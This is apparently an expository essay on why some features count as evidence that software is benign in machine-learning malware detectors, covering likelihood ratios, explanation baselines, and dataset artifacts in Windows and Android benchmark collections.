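*On Benign Features in Malware Detection* (Cao, Badihi and colleagues, 2020) describes an Android feature, related to keeping users logged in, that appeared in 2% of malicious apps and 50% of benign ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04. If half of all apps are malicious, the feature lowers the odds that an app is malware from 1 to 0.04, which is a probability of 0.04 / 1.04 ≈ 4%.

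Malware is 0.98 / 0.50 = 1.96 times as likely as benign apps to lack the feature, so an app without it has a 1.96 / 2.96 ≈ 66% chance of being malware. Absence is much weaker evidence than presence because half of all benign apps lack the feature too.

Now suppose that only 1 app in 100 is malicious. Of 10,000 apps, 100 are malware and 9,900 are benign. The feature appears in two of the malicious apps and 4,950 of the benign ones, so an app with it has a 2 / 4,952 ≈ 0.04% chance of being malware. The feature is missing from 98 malicious apps and 4,950 benign ones, so an app without it has about a 1.9% chance of being malware and is still almost certainly benign.

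If 95% of malware and 97% of benign apps have a feature, its presence barely changes the odds that an app is malware, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.98.

| Frequency in malware | Frequency in benign apps | Malware among all apps | Chance of malware if present | Chance of malware if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1 in 2 | 3.8% | 66.2% |
| 2% | 50% | 1 in 100 | 0.04% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 97% | 1 in 2 | 49.5% | 62.5% |
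| 95% | 97% | 1 in 100 | 0.98% | 1.7% |

With equal classes, 62.5% of the apps that lack the common feature are malware, because 5% of malware lacks it and only 3% of benign apps do. But few apps lack it, so this rarely helps. Someone who guessed from the common feature alone would be right 51% of the time, compared with 74% for the feature that Cao and colleagues found.

Several weak features can together provide strong evidence. If features are independent within each class, one can multiply their ratios, so ten features with a ratio of 0.7 each give 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, which is slightly stronger evidence than the single ratio of 0.04. But real features often occur together, as MAIN and LAUNCHER do, and counting those two as separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate their weight.

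A feature's likelihood ratio can also change. If malware authors added the login feature until half of their apps had it, its ratio would rise from 0.04 to 1.

### Why benign programs are more varied

A feature is most useful as benign evidence if many benign programs have it and little malware does. Such features are scarce because benign programs, which include games, banking apps, printer drivers and calculators, have little in common beyond being harmless. If they were split evenly among 50 kinds, a feature found only in calculators would cover just 2% of them, even if no malware had it. To cover most benign programs, a feature has to be something nearly all 50 kinds need, such as an opening screen or internet access. Malware often needs these too, because it runs on the same phones and is made to look like an ordinary app. The login feature is better evidence than this reasoning would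 suggest, but half of the benign apps still lack it.

Malware varies too, but its writers have fewer goals. Stiborek and colleagues reason that malware must do certain things to earn its owner money, such as download advertisements, encrypt files or steal passwords. They ran about 231,000 Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and recorded which files, registry entries and servers each one used. They trained their detector on 5%, 10%, 20% and 100% of the older programs and tested it on 110,140 newer ones.

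The detector missed 5.2% of the malware when trained on 5% of the data, and 4.6% when trained on all of it. The share of benign programs it wrongly flagged fell much more as the training data grew, and was still falling between 20% of the data (8.1%) and all of it (6.7%). Stiborek and colleagues take this to mean that benign behaviour is harder to learn, possibly because malware behaves more uniformly.

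This fits the argument, but nearly 70% of the malware the detector missed belonged to families with fewer than 100 training samples. It seems that malware is uniform mainly within its large families, and that a detector has to learn the small ones almost separately. The training data also contained more malware than benign software (72,963 programs against 48,152), which may have made malware easier to learn.

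### Detectors trained on one class

A one-class detector is trained on examples of a single class and scores new programs by how well they fit it. Training on benign programs alone is attractive because malware examples can be scarce and out of date. But a detector that accepts every kind of benign program may also accept a lot of malware. Autoencoders are one example. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, and a poor reconstruction marks the input as abnormal. According to *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection* (2025), autoencoders trained on diverse data may also reconstruct abnormal inputs well, and so miss more of them.

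Cao and colleagues object that a detector trained only on benign apps will mostly learn benign features and accept malware that has them. They expect the opposite problem from a detector trained only on malware, which may flag benign apps because they resemble malware. Neither detector can estimate the likelihood ratio, a feature's frequency in malware divided by its frequency in benign apps, because each is trained on only one class. A benign-only detector can learn that 97% of benign apps have a certain feature, but not that 95% of malware has it too. A malware-only detector can learn only the 95% figure and may treat the feature as a sign of malice.

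A benign-only detector can still work if it finds a regularity that runs through most of the class. Sung, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Name2Pkg*, use only an Android app's displayed name and its package name, the identifier that the system uses. They trained a network on 50,184 benign apps to predict the package name from the displayed name, one character at a time. An app gets a high anomaly score if its package name is improbable given its displayed name:

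S = −(1/n) × Σ log P(character t | earlier characters, app name)

Here n is the length of the package name. Sung and colleagues used 6,273 other benign apps to set the threshold, then tested the detector on 6,273 more and on 4,399 malicious apps. It caught 88.5% of the malware and flagged 4.4% of the benign apps. At a stricter threshold, it caught 65.6% and flagged 1%. A version that didn't use the displayed name caught 69.2% and flagged about 5%, so the match between the two names mattered.

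Developers of apps as different as calculators and games tend to choose package names that fit the app. A malware author could do the same with almost no effort. The test also excluded apps whose names were mostly in non-Latin scripts, which removed about two thirds of the malware collected. If only 1 app in 100 were malicious, just 17% of the apps flagged at the looser threshold would be malware. Sung and colleagues therefore propose the method as a lightweight first filter before a closer analysis.

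### Evidence of where a program comes from

A matching name is evidence of a program's identity, not of its behaviour. Other evidence of identity, such as a known publisher, a valid signature or a long safe history, is much harder to fake, so one could object that it does show a program is benign.

Windows programs can have an Authenticode signature, which ties a file to the certificate of whoever signed it. If anyone changes the code afterwards, the signature no longer matches. In the study by Aonzo and colleagues, the signature ranked fourth in importance among 13 groups of features for the experts, fifth for a random forest and sixth for a neural network.

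Part of the argument above does not apply to such evidence. An attacker can easily add an opening screen to malware, but to add another company's valid signature they would have to steal the company's signing key, bribe an employee or break into the place where the company builds its software. A long history takes time to build. These features can therefore remain rare in malware even when attackers know that classifiers use them, so their likelihood ratios should change less than that of the login feature.

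Even a valid signature does not guarantee that a program is benign. It shows who signed the code and that nobody has changed it since, but a publisher can sign harmful code, knowingly or not. *Computer Security and the Internet* warns that a dishonest developer, or outsiders who break into a project's repository, can put malware into its source code. The publisher may then sign the result as usual. The Ask.com toolbar reached users through an installer from Oracle, a well-known company, and Microsoft later classified the toolbar as malware.

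A long safe history comes closer to evidence of behaviour, because it means many people ran the program and nobody reported harm. It is most informative about the exact version they ran, and even that version can become dangerous if it downloads files from a website that someone else takes over.

A valid signature in an explanation gives an analyst good reason to trust the program's origin, but does not show whether the classifier found any sign of what the program does. A classifier that reads raw bytes may also recognise part of a certificate without checking that the signature is valid. Drebin has no signature feature, but its component names and network addresses can identify a developer. The address of the world-clock website in the benign app that Warnecke and colleagues examined may be an example.

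## How the explanation method can make a common feature look important

A feature that nearly every app has can do little to separate malware from benign apps, but an explanation can still rank it as the strongest evidence that an app is benign. Because the feature is almost always present, its weight adds the same amount to nearly every app's score, so training may store part of the classifier's constant term in that weight. If the explanation method compares the app with one that has no features, it counts the whole weight as evidence.

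### A constant hidden in a weight

Suppose every app in the training data has feature j, so x_j is always 1. Adding any number c to the feature's weight and subtracting it from the bias leaves every score unchanged:

(w_j + c) × 1 + (b − c) = w_j + b

The data therefore determine only the sum, s = w_j + b. How s is divided between w_j and b depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that training minimises along with the classification errors. A linear SVM usually penalises the sum of the squared weights.

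If the penalty covers only w, training can move the whole sum into the bias for free, so w_j = 0. If it covers the bias too, training minimises w_j² + b², and for a fixed sum

w_j² + b² = [ s² + (w_j − b)² ] / 2

This is smallest when w_j = b = s/2. If the model has no bias, b = 0, so w_j = s.

The toy classifier from earlier had a weight of −0.5 for LAUNCHER and a bias of −0.1. If every app has LAUNCHER, only the sum of −0.6 matters, and each row below gives every app the same score. (In practice, the penalty would also change the sum a little.)

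| Treatment of the bias | LAUNCHER's weight | Bias | LAUNCHER's attribution against an empty app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not penalised | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Penalised like a weight | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| No bias | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The three classifiers agree about every app, but LAUNCHER is missing from the explanation in the top row and is the strongest benign evidence in the other two. The bias never appears in an explanation because it is also part of the empty app's score. The constant also tends to look like benign evidence, because an app with nothing suspicious should be classified as benign, so the sum is usually negative.

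Several universal features divide the constant among them. With three of them and a penalised bias, each would get a weight of −0.15.

If 98% of apps have a feature, its weight is only slightly better determined than if all of them had it. Moving c from the bias to that weight changes only the scores of the 2% without the feature, and those already well on the correct side of the boundary add nothing to an SVM's loss. The split between bias and weight can therefore still depend mostly on the penalty.

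### What common software does with the bias

LIBLINEAR, a library by Fan, Chang and colleagues for training linear classifiers, uses no bias by default, according to its FAQ. With the option "-B 1", it adds a constant feature to every example and penalises that feature's weight like the others. *LIBLINEAR*, the paper on the library, notes that since version 2.40, users of some of its training algorithms can exempt the bias from the penalty.

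Scikit-learn's *LinearSVC* is built on LIBLINEAR but, unlike LIBLINEAR, includes a bias by default and penalises it. With default settings, a universal feature would therefore get the whole constant in LIBLINEAR and half of it in LinearSVC. If a paper mentions only "a linear SVM", readers cannot tell which of these applies.

Raising LinearSVC's intercept_scaling setting weakens the penalty on the bias. At a value of k, the penalty is b²/k², and a universal feature gets a weight of s/(1 + k²). This weight is half the constant s at the default of k = 1 and about 1% of it at k = 10.

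Users can also switch the bias off in scikit-learn, but they are then expected to centre the data by subtracting each feature's average. Centring turns a feature found in every app into a column of zeros, which cannot act as a constant term. However, centring is impractical for features like Drebin's, because the vectors are nearly all zeros and centring would leave hardly any. Without centring or a bias, common features have to supply the constant that the bias would have provided.

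### One weight and two baselines

The size of an attribution also depends on the app used for comparison. In an invented example, a classifier has a bias of +1.0 and two features that both lower the malware score. One has a weight of −0.8 and occurs in 98% of apps, and the other has a weight of −1.2 and occurs in 26%. An app with only the common feature scores 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2, so the classifier classifies it as malware.

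Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline compares this app with one that has none of the features. Linear SHAP compares it with the average app, scoring each feature as w_j(x_j − mean), where the mean is the share of apps that have the feature.

| Feature | Weight | Share of apps | In this app? | Against an empty app | Against the average app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | −0.8 | 98% | yes | −0.8 | −0.016 |
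| Rarer | −1.2 | 26% | no | 0 | +0.312 |
| Sum | | | | −0.8 | +0.296 |

The common feature's attribution is fifty times larger with the empty app as the baseline. The rarer feature's attribution instead falls to zero, because both the app being explained and the baseline lack it. Yet the app counts as malware because it lacks this feature, and would score −1.0 with it. The explanation of the malicious verdict therefore contains only the common feature, which points towards benign.

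Both columns are arithmetically correct. The empty app scores +1.0 and the average app −0.096, and each column adds up to the difference between the corresponding score and +0.2. An analyst who sees only the first column, without the empty app's score, cannot tell why the classifier flagged the app.

The difference comes from the baseline, not the method. Integrated Gradients starting from the average app would also give −0.016, and SHAP with an empty app as its background would give −0.8. So knowing which method was used is not enough to interpret the numbers. For example, SHAP as Warnecke and colleagues describe it only switches features off, as LIME does, so it does not compare a program with the average one.

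The test of descriptive accuracy switches off the features that an explanation method highlights. Switching off a feature the app already lacks changes nothing, so a method that correctly highlighted such a feature would score lower. This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients scored well on Drebin+, because the method and the test define absence in the same way.

Averaging over many apps does not remove the effect. A feature's average absolute attribution is |w|p when the baseline is an empty app, where p is the share of apps that have the feature. It is 2|w|p(1 − p) when the baseline is the average app, which falls to zero as p approaches 1. In the illustration, the common feature averages 0.78 and the rarer one 0.31 with the empty app as baseline, compared with 0.03 and 0.46 with the average app.

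In a linear model, the two baselines can give opposite signs to a count, but for a yes-or-no feature they can differ only in size. Suppose each font in a PDF lowers the malware score by 0.1, and the average file has five fonts. If a file has two fonts, comparing it with an empty file gives them −0.1 × 2 = −0.2, so they look like evidence that the file is benign. Comparing it with the average file gives them −0.1 × (2 − 5) = +0.3, so they look like evidence that it is malicious.

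### Choosing what to compare with

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear which question the explanation answers. Someone who asks why a program passed as benign usually wants to know how it differs from malware, but neither an empty program nor an average one represents malware as a baseline.

The PDF frequencies given earlier show how much this matters. Fonts (count_font) occur in 98.4% of benign files and 20.8% of malicious files, while the end-of-file feature (pos_eof_min) occurs in 100% of benign files and 93.4% of malicious files. Suppose a file has both features and a linear classifier gives each a hypothetical weight of −1.

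| Comparison | count_font | pos_eof_min |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Average malicious file | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| Average file, half of them malicious | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| Average benign file | −0.02 | 0.00 |

When the baseline is an empty file, the two features look equally important, although only fonts separate the classes well. When the baseline is the average benign file, both look irrelevant. Comparing with malicious files shows the difference, because each feature's attribution is then its weight times the share of malware that lacks it.

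SHAP can therefore understate a common feature's importance as easily as a zero baseline can overstate it. If 96% of the files were benign, as in the Drebin data, the average file would be close to a benign one, and count_font would get a SHAP value of only −0.05. A feature with a small SHAP value may still separate the classes.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that the reference point, or baseline, should be neutral for the classifier and therefore lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier favours neither class. Their algorithm finds points on the boundary and picks one for each input. They tested it only on synthetic data.

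One advantage of a boundary baseline is that, in a linear model, the attributions add up to the app's score. But the boundary contains many points, and they can give different explanations. In the two-feature illustration above, no possible app scores exactly zero, so a boundary baseline must contain fractions of features. Starting from half of each feature gives −0.4 for the common feature and +0.6 for the missing one. Starting from the whole common feature and a sixth of the missing one gives 0 and +0.2. Both pairs add up to +0.2, but the individual attributions depend on the rule for picking a point.

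Morasso and colleagues also mention a difficulty raised by Ancona and colleagues, that a baseline is supposed to represent a missing feature but has to use values from the range of ordinary inputs. In Drebin's encoding, 0 means that an app lacks a permission, which may be informative, but the zero baseline also uses 0 to mean "nothing to explain".

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how researchers prepare the data. Many rescale each feature to an average of zero before training, so an all-zero vector describes the average program. Integrated Gradients with this baseline then gives the common feature a score of −0.016 instead of −0.8.

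### Features that occur together

Drebin+'s explanation for the app with the world-clock address lists INTERNET twice, once as a requested permission and once as a permission the code uses. It also lists two addresses on the same website. When features overlap like this, a reader can learn little about each one separately from its weight.

If two features always occur together, the data again determine only the sum of their weights, and a penalty on squared weights splits that sum equally. An example in the scikit-learn documentation fits ridge regression, a linear model with this penalty, to two identical columns, and each gets a coefficient of 0.345. A single column would get 0.543 by the same calculation, so duplicating a feature makes each copy look weaker, although the pair has more weight in total. The PDF features title_num and title_uc may split weight this way, since within each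 class they have the same frequency as each other.

Features that nearly always occur together can also get weights with opposite signs. Suppose MAIN and LAUNCHER together contribute −0.6, and a handful of apps have MAIN without LAUNCHER. Those few apps determine how training splits the −0.6 between the two features. If they are malware that hides its icon, training might give MAIN a weight of +0.2 and LAUNCHER a weight of −0.8. Ordinary apps still get −0.6 from the pair, but LAUNCHER looks like strong evidence of benignity and MAIN like weak evidence of malice.

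An explanation method can redistribute credit a second time. SHAP has to estimate the score when some features are unknown, which it can do in two ways. The *interventional* version fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. The *conditional* version fills them in based on how they relate to the known ones. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two agree only when all features are independent.

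In an invented example, a classifier gives title_uc a weight of −0.6 and title_num a weight of zero, and half of all files have both features while the other half have neither. For a file with both, the interventional version assigns −0.3 to title_uc and nothing to title_num. In the conditional version, learning either feature reveals the other, so each gets −0.15, even though title_num has no effect on the classifier's output.

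SHAP's documentation describes the interventional version as "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data". Someone who wants to know what a classifier learned should normally prefer the interventional version, although it evaluates the classifier on feature combinations that never occur, such as a title with capital letters in a file without a title. For linear models on sparse data, which is how one would normally store Drebin's vectors, the software supports only the interventional version.

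### Importance without a sign

Some methods report only how much a feature matters. Morasso and colleagues say it is common practice to keep only the absolute values of attributions. An analyst then cannot tell whether a common feature supported the benign verdict or counted against it.

Perasso and colleagues measured importance this way for Windows programs. They applied Integrated Gradients to 210 benign and 210 malicious files, squared the attributions, and calculated each file region's share of the total. For MalConv, the unused slack bytes between sections received 26% of the total in benign files and 9% in malware. For BBDNN, the shares were 41% and 11%.

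Squaring the contributions removes their sign, so the share for slack bytes doesn't show whether they push the classifier toward a benign or a malicious verdict. Suppose a benign program's code contributes −0.6 in one block, where negative values favor a benign verdict. If its slack bytes contribute −0.4, their share is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 31%. The share is also 31% if they contribute +0.4 and the program is classified as benign despite them. Perasso and colleagues add that larger regions contribute more to these totals, so part of the difference between the classes may come from how much slack space the files have.

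A classifier designed to explain itself can have the same limitation. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, which compares a program with learned patterns typical of each class. XSEC reached 98.95% accuracy on PDF malware, compared with 99.85% for the best ordinary networks tested. Each pattern has a mask that selects the features it uses. XSEC explains a benign verdict by adding up the masks of the best-matching benign patterns, weighted by how well they match.

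The resulting scores cannot be negative, so they never show evidence against the verdict. They also do not show whether a selected feature was present, so a high score for fonts could mean that the file matched a benign pattern either because it has fonts or because it has none.

### Neural networks

Neural networks also have biases, and the weight on a universal feature can act as part of a bias even without a penalty. Each unit in the first hidden layer adds up its weighted inputs and a bias. The gradient of the training error with respect to a weight equals the gradient for the bias times the feature's value. If that value is always 1, every training step changes the weight and the bias by the same amount. With three universal features, the bias accounts for only a quarter of the change in the unit's constant term during training. A penalty on the weights but not the biases would shift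 more of the constant into the bias.

This may partly explain why touchscreen, LAUNCHER and INTERNET marked benign apps in Drebin+. Confirming it would require the features' frequencies and the network's weights. Repeating the explanations with malicious apps as baselines would also help. If the three features are almost equally common in both classes, their attributions should shrink with those baselines.

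Baselines cause more trouble in a network than in a linear model. No real app is empty, so the network's output for an empty app is an extrapolation. The average app is no more realistic, because it has 98% of one permission and 26% of another. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that a baseline that never occurs may be a problem, and that such baselines are common when there are many features.

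The empty app's score also limits what Integrated Gradients can show. Suppose a network gives an ordinary app a benign probability of 0.99 and the empty app 0.98. The attributions must then add up to 0.01, so either they are all tiny or large positive and negative ones cancel out. A top-ten list looks the same in both cases, because some feature ranks first even when all the attributions are tiny.

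Expected Gradients avoids relying on one unrealistic baseline by averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines, typically drawn from the data (*FRInGe*, 2026). Each baseline is then a real program, although the paths between programs still pass through impossible ones. In a linear model, the result is again w_j(x_j − mean), so drawing the baselines from all programs would shrink the attributions of common features, as linear SHAP does. One can instead draw the baselines from malware alone. *FRInGe* cites a similar choice in particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

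The practical effect of the choice of baseline is better documented for images than for malware. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs using DiffID, a score that is higher when an explanation identifies the pixels that most influence the output. The score was 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Blurring removes detail but keeps the rest of the picture, and there is no obvious way to do the same to a list of permissions.

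### Raw bytes

A network that reads raw bytes has no natural zero, because the byte 0 is ordinary content. Byte values are only codes, so 200 is not "more" than 100. MalConv and BBDNN turn each byte into a vector of eight or ten numbers. Integrated Gradients follows a path between these vectors, and the points in between don't correspond to any byte.

An average baseline is hardly more useful than zeros, because position 5,000 may hold code in one program and a picture in another, and an average byte describes neither. Perasso and colleagues instead fill their baseline with a padding symbol that is outside the 256 possible byte values. Their attributions therefore compare a program with an empty input, so a byte may get credit simply because the file extends that far.

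Slack bytes are usually zeros. Integrated Gradients multiplies by each byte's difference from a baseline file, so with a baseline of all zeros, it would give every zero slack byte an attribution of exactly zero. Using that baseline could remove most of the 41% that BBDNN's slack bytes received in benign files, without any change to the network.

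## Telling a dataset artifact from real evidence that software is benign

An attribution can describe a classifier correctly without showing whether the classifier learned anything useful. Suppose slack bytes lower MalConv's malware score. The reason may be that benign programs in general have more unused space than malware, or that the benign programs in one collection happen to come from similar compilers. To find out which, one has to look at how researchers collected the programs and where people will use the classifier.

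### Four kinds of feature

A feature's likelihood ratio depends on the set of programs used to calculate it. It can differ between the collected data and the programs the classifier is used on in practice, and it can change again once attackers know what the classifier relies on. These three values, together with what the feature measures, distinguish four kinds of feature.

| Kind | Ratio in the collected data | Ratio in use | Ratio once attackers respond | Example |
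|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evidence | far from 1 | far from 1 | moves towards 1 only if malware hides or gives up the behaviour | code that intercepts text messages |
| Circumstantial evidence | far from 1 | far from 1 | moves slowly, because faking the feature is expensive | a valid signature from a known company |
| Copyable evidence | far from 1 | far from 1 | close to 1 | a company's name in the program's text |
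| Dataset artifact | far from 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 | the disk name of the machine that ran the benign programs |

Behavioural evidence that software is benign is usually the absence of something, such as permission to send text messages, because software that does something harmless can also do something harmful. Most features that count towards a benign verdict therefore belong to the other three kinds.

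Researchers define artifacts in different ways. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) call a correlation spurious if it comes from something unrelated to the security problem. Their example is a network detector that learns a range of addresses, instead of what attacks look like, because most of the attacks in its training data came from one region. Perasso and colleagues call a correlation spurious if the classifier relies on a feature that experts know to be useless. By either definition, someone could call a valid signature an artifact because it has nothing to do with behaviour. By the definition in the table, a signature is an artifact only if it stops separating malware from benign software when the classifier is in use.

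Arp, Quiring and colleagues also note that a correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another. They advise researchers to state a classifier's purpose in advance and then check whether the correlations it learned fit that purpose.

### How collections of benign programs leave marks

Malware is easier to collect than benign software. In *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, Raff and Nicholas (2020) explain that volunteers share malware on dedicated websites, and that researchers can catch it with honeypots, which are computers deliberately left open to infection. Benign programs do not spread by themselves, and copyright limits who may share them. Raff and Nicholas knew of no work on how diverse benign collections are or how to obtain a representative one.

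Researchers therefore often take the two classes from different places. Suppose a feature depends only on a program's source and not on whether the program is harmful. Its frequency in a class is then

P(feature | class) = Σ_s P(source s | class) × P(feature | source s)

If both classes come from the same sources in the same proportions, the sums are equal and the likelihood ratio is 1. But if all the malware comes from one source and all the benign programs from another, the ratio only compares the two sources, and a classifier cannot distinguish it from a ratio that reflects harm.

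A Windows installation is the easiest source of benign Windows programs. According to Raff and Nicholas, most studies use one, and models trained on its files have learned to look for the text "Microsoft Windows" and classify everything else as malware. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), which introduced MalConv, describes such models as recognising "from Microsoft" instead of "benign".

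Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017), in *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. One training set combined malware from VirusShare, a public collection, with benign files that came almost entirely from Windows. The other came from an industry partner, which had sampled both classes to resemble the files on customers' machines. The table shows the accuracy of Extra Trees, a method similar to a random forest, with both classes weighted equally.

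| Tested on | Trained on Windows files and VirusShare malware | Trained on the partner's files |
|---|---|---|
| Windows files and VirusShare malware | 99.1% | 86.4% |
| The partner's files | 69.9% | 80.7% |
| Open Malware (malware only) | 99.9% | 85.5% |

The classifier trained on Windows files looks excellent in the first and last rows. A classifier that labels everything malware unless it comes from Microsoft would do well on both tests, because a test set of only malware cannot measure false alarms. If this classifier also caught 99.9% of the partner's malware, it must have correctly labeled only about 40% of the partner's benign programs.

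This classifier used only fields from the PE header, so it could not have searched for Microsoft's name in the program's text. Neither could the Adobe Malware Classifier, a small decision tree whose inputs were seven numbers, including the number of sections and the size of the debug data. *EMBER* (2018), the paper on the dataset of that name, repeats a suggestion that the tree mainly separates Windows files from other files, because most of its benign examples came from Windows. Deleting a telltale word from the data would not have helped either classifier, since many harmless details of how Microsoft builds its programs also identify them.

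*Mal2GCN* (2021) uses both system files from Windows XP to Windows 10 and programs from download sites as benign examples. The paper warns that if a classifier's benign examples were all Windows files, an attacker could evade it just by adding Windows-related text to malware. That text would be easy to copy, and it would also be a dataset artifact, because most benign programs in use do not come from Microsoft.

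Chocolatey, a collection of Windows software packages that volunteers maintain and moderators review, is a more varied source. For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) installed all of its community packages on a clean Windows 10 machine and collected the executable files. After filtering, they had 16,611 benign programs with more than 1,400 different signers, so no single company's name could identify the benign class. But somebody had packaged all of these programs for the public and a moderator had approved them, while the malware came from files that users had submitted to VirusTotal. A classifier could still learn the marks of properly published software, such as a signature or complete version information.

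Security companies can avoid part of this problem by collecting benign programs where their products run, but few academic groups have access to such data. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015) uses 81,910 benign programs, mainly from the customer networks of the security company Invincea. The paper argues that a realistic benign class matters more than a realistic malicious one, because the benign programs determine the estimated false alarm rate.

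Filtering can also create artifacts. A common rule labels a file benign if no antivirus scanner flags it and malicious if more than 30% do, and discards the rest. Raff and Nicholas object that this removes the most difficult and informative files. They also cite evidence that scanners raise more false alarms on benign programs that are packed. Requiring zero alarms will therefore tend to remove packed programs from the benign class, which makes packing a stronger sign of malware in the dataset than it is in reality.

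The computer that runs the programs can also introduce an artifact. In *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues classified programs using logs of the programs' behavior. In their Windows data, file paths in the malware logs contained "HarddiskVolume2", the disk of a virtual machine, while those in the benign logs contained "HarddiskVolume3". Gwak and colleagues noticed this difference and left such fields out.

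Gwak and colleagues found a less obvious artifact only by explaining the classifier. A random forest reached 100% accuracy on 148 benign and 148 malicious scripts, and SHAP showed that it relied mainly on four file operations. One of these, a request for a file's extended attributes, occurred an average of 79 times in benign logs and 1.5 times in malicious ones. When they recorded both classes in the same environment, the averages were 4.4 and 6.4. After they recorded the scripts again in several environments, accuracy was 85%. An analyst might have taken the four features for behavioural evidence because they count file operations, but most of the difference between the classes came from the machines used to record the scripts.

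It is still common to take malware and benign programs from different sources. *HilEnT* (2026) pairs two malware collections, one from 2015 and one from 2020 to 2023, with the same set of benign programs from a third source. A Polytechnic of Porto study, covered in Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026), tested Windows detectors on data unlike their training data.

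### Android apps from different stores

Apps also carry traces of the store they came from. AndroZoo, a research archive, had more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources when Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined it. About 80% of all the apps came from Google Play, but 70% of those that at least ten virus scanners flagged came from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores the source will therefore get mostly Google Play apps in the benign class and mostly Chinese-market apps in the malicious class. Arp, Quiring and colleagues found a similar bias in the Drebin dataset.

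To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The first also had 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina, while the second had 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained linear SVMs on both datasets, using the features of two detectors, Drebin and OPSEQS.

| Measure | Drebin: Chinese malware | Drebin: Google Play malware | OPSEQS: Chinese malware | OPSEQS: Google Play malware |
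|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

Drebin's accuracy barely changed because benign apps outnumber malware ten to one, so labeling every app benign would give an accuracy of 0.909. Recall, the share of malware detected, shows the problem more clearly. At the measured recall, Drebin would miss 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese stores and 154 of every 1,000 from Google Play.

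The address play.google.com was among the five features that best identified the benign class. It probably appears in apps because developers link to their own page in the Google Play store. Arp, Quiring and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned to tell where apps came from rather than whether they were malicious.

The fall in recall alone does not prove that the classifier relied on origin. Google screens the apps in its store, so the malware left there may be better disguised and harder for any classifier to detect. The comparison cannot separate this effect from that of origin, because both the training and the test malware changed. The address is more direct evidence, since a link to a store has no bearing on whether an app is harmful. Removing the address probably wouldn't have solved the problem, though. OPSEQS, whose name suggests that it works from sequences of instructions,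 lost even more recall than Drebin.

Whether the address is an artifact depends on who uses the classifier. Suppose it appears in 40% of Google Play apps and 5% of apps from Chinese stores, whether or not the apps are malicious. (These percentages are invented.) In the last row below, 80% of benign apps and 20% of malicious apps come from Google Play.

| Where the apps come from | Malware with the address | Benign apps with the address | Likelihood ratio |
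|---|---|---|---|
| Benign from Google Play, malware from Chinese stores | 5% | 40% | 0.13 |
| Everything from Google Play | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Both classes from both stores | 12% | 33% | 0.36 |

If Google used the classifier to screen its own store, the Google Play address would be useless. For someone who installs apps from both stores, it would be real evidence, because apps from one store are more often malicious. But a classifier trained on the data in the first row would give the address too much weight. Any malware author can also add a link to Google Play, so the address would stay useful only until attackers did this.

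### Packed and unpacked Windows programs

Mohammed and Zhang changed the benign class instead of the malicious one. They used a collection that Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) assembled for *When Malware is Packin' Heat*. It contains 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed benign ones and 4,396 unpacked benign ones. According to that paper, developers of benign software also pack their programs, to protect intellectual property and prevent unlicensed use.

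They built six mixtures, each with 4,396 packed malicious programs and about as many benign ones. The share of benign programs that were packed was zero in the first mixture and about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% in the others. They trained TabNet, a neural network, five times on each mixture and used TRUSTEE's surrogate trees to find its most important features.

With no packed benign programs in the dataset, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV". These letters are four machine instructions read as characters: push ecx, push ecx, push ebx and push esi. The instructions save values before a function does its work. Mohammed and Zhang traced the pattern to Microsoft's compiler. Packing a program usually removes it.

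The paper's table lists QQSV in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign programs and in 339 to 373 of the packed malicious ones, depending on the run, but its text gives at least 3,350 occurrences in the benign programs. That figure may be the total for both classes, since 3,018 and 339 add up to 3,357.

Once some of the benign programs were packed, the top features were mostly short byte sequences from digital certificates. These sequences occur in the block that a developer attaches to the end of a file when signing it. The table shows one run from each of three mixtures.

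| Benign programs that are packed | Top feature | Benign programs with it | Malware with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | QQSV | 68.7% | 7.7% | 0.11 |
| 40% | certificate bytes | 63.5% | 4.1% | 0.06 |
| 80% | certificate bytes | 65.7% | 3.5% | 0.05 |

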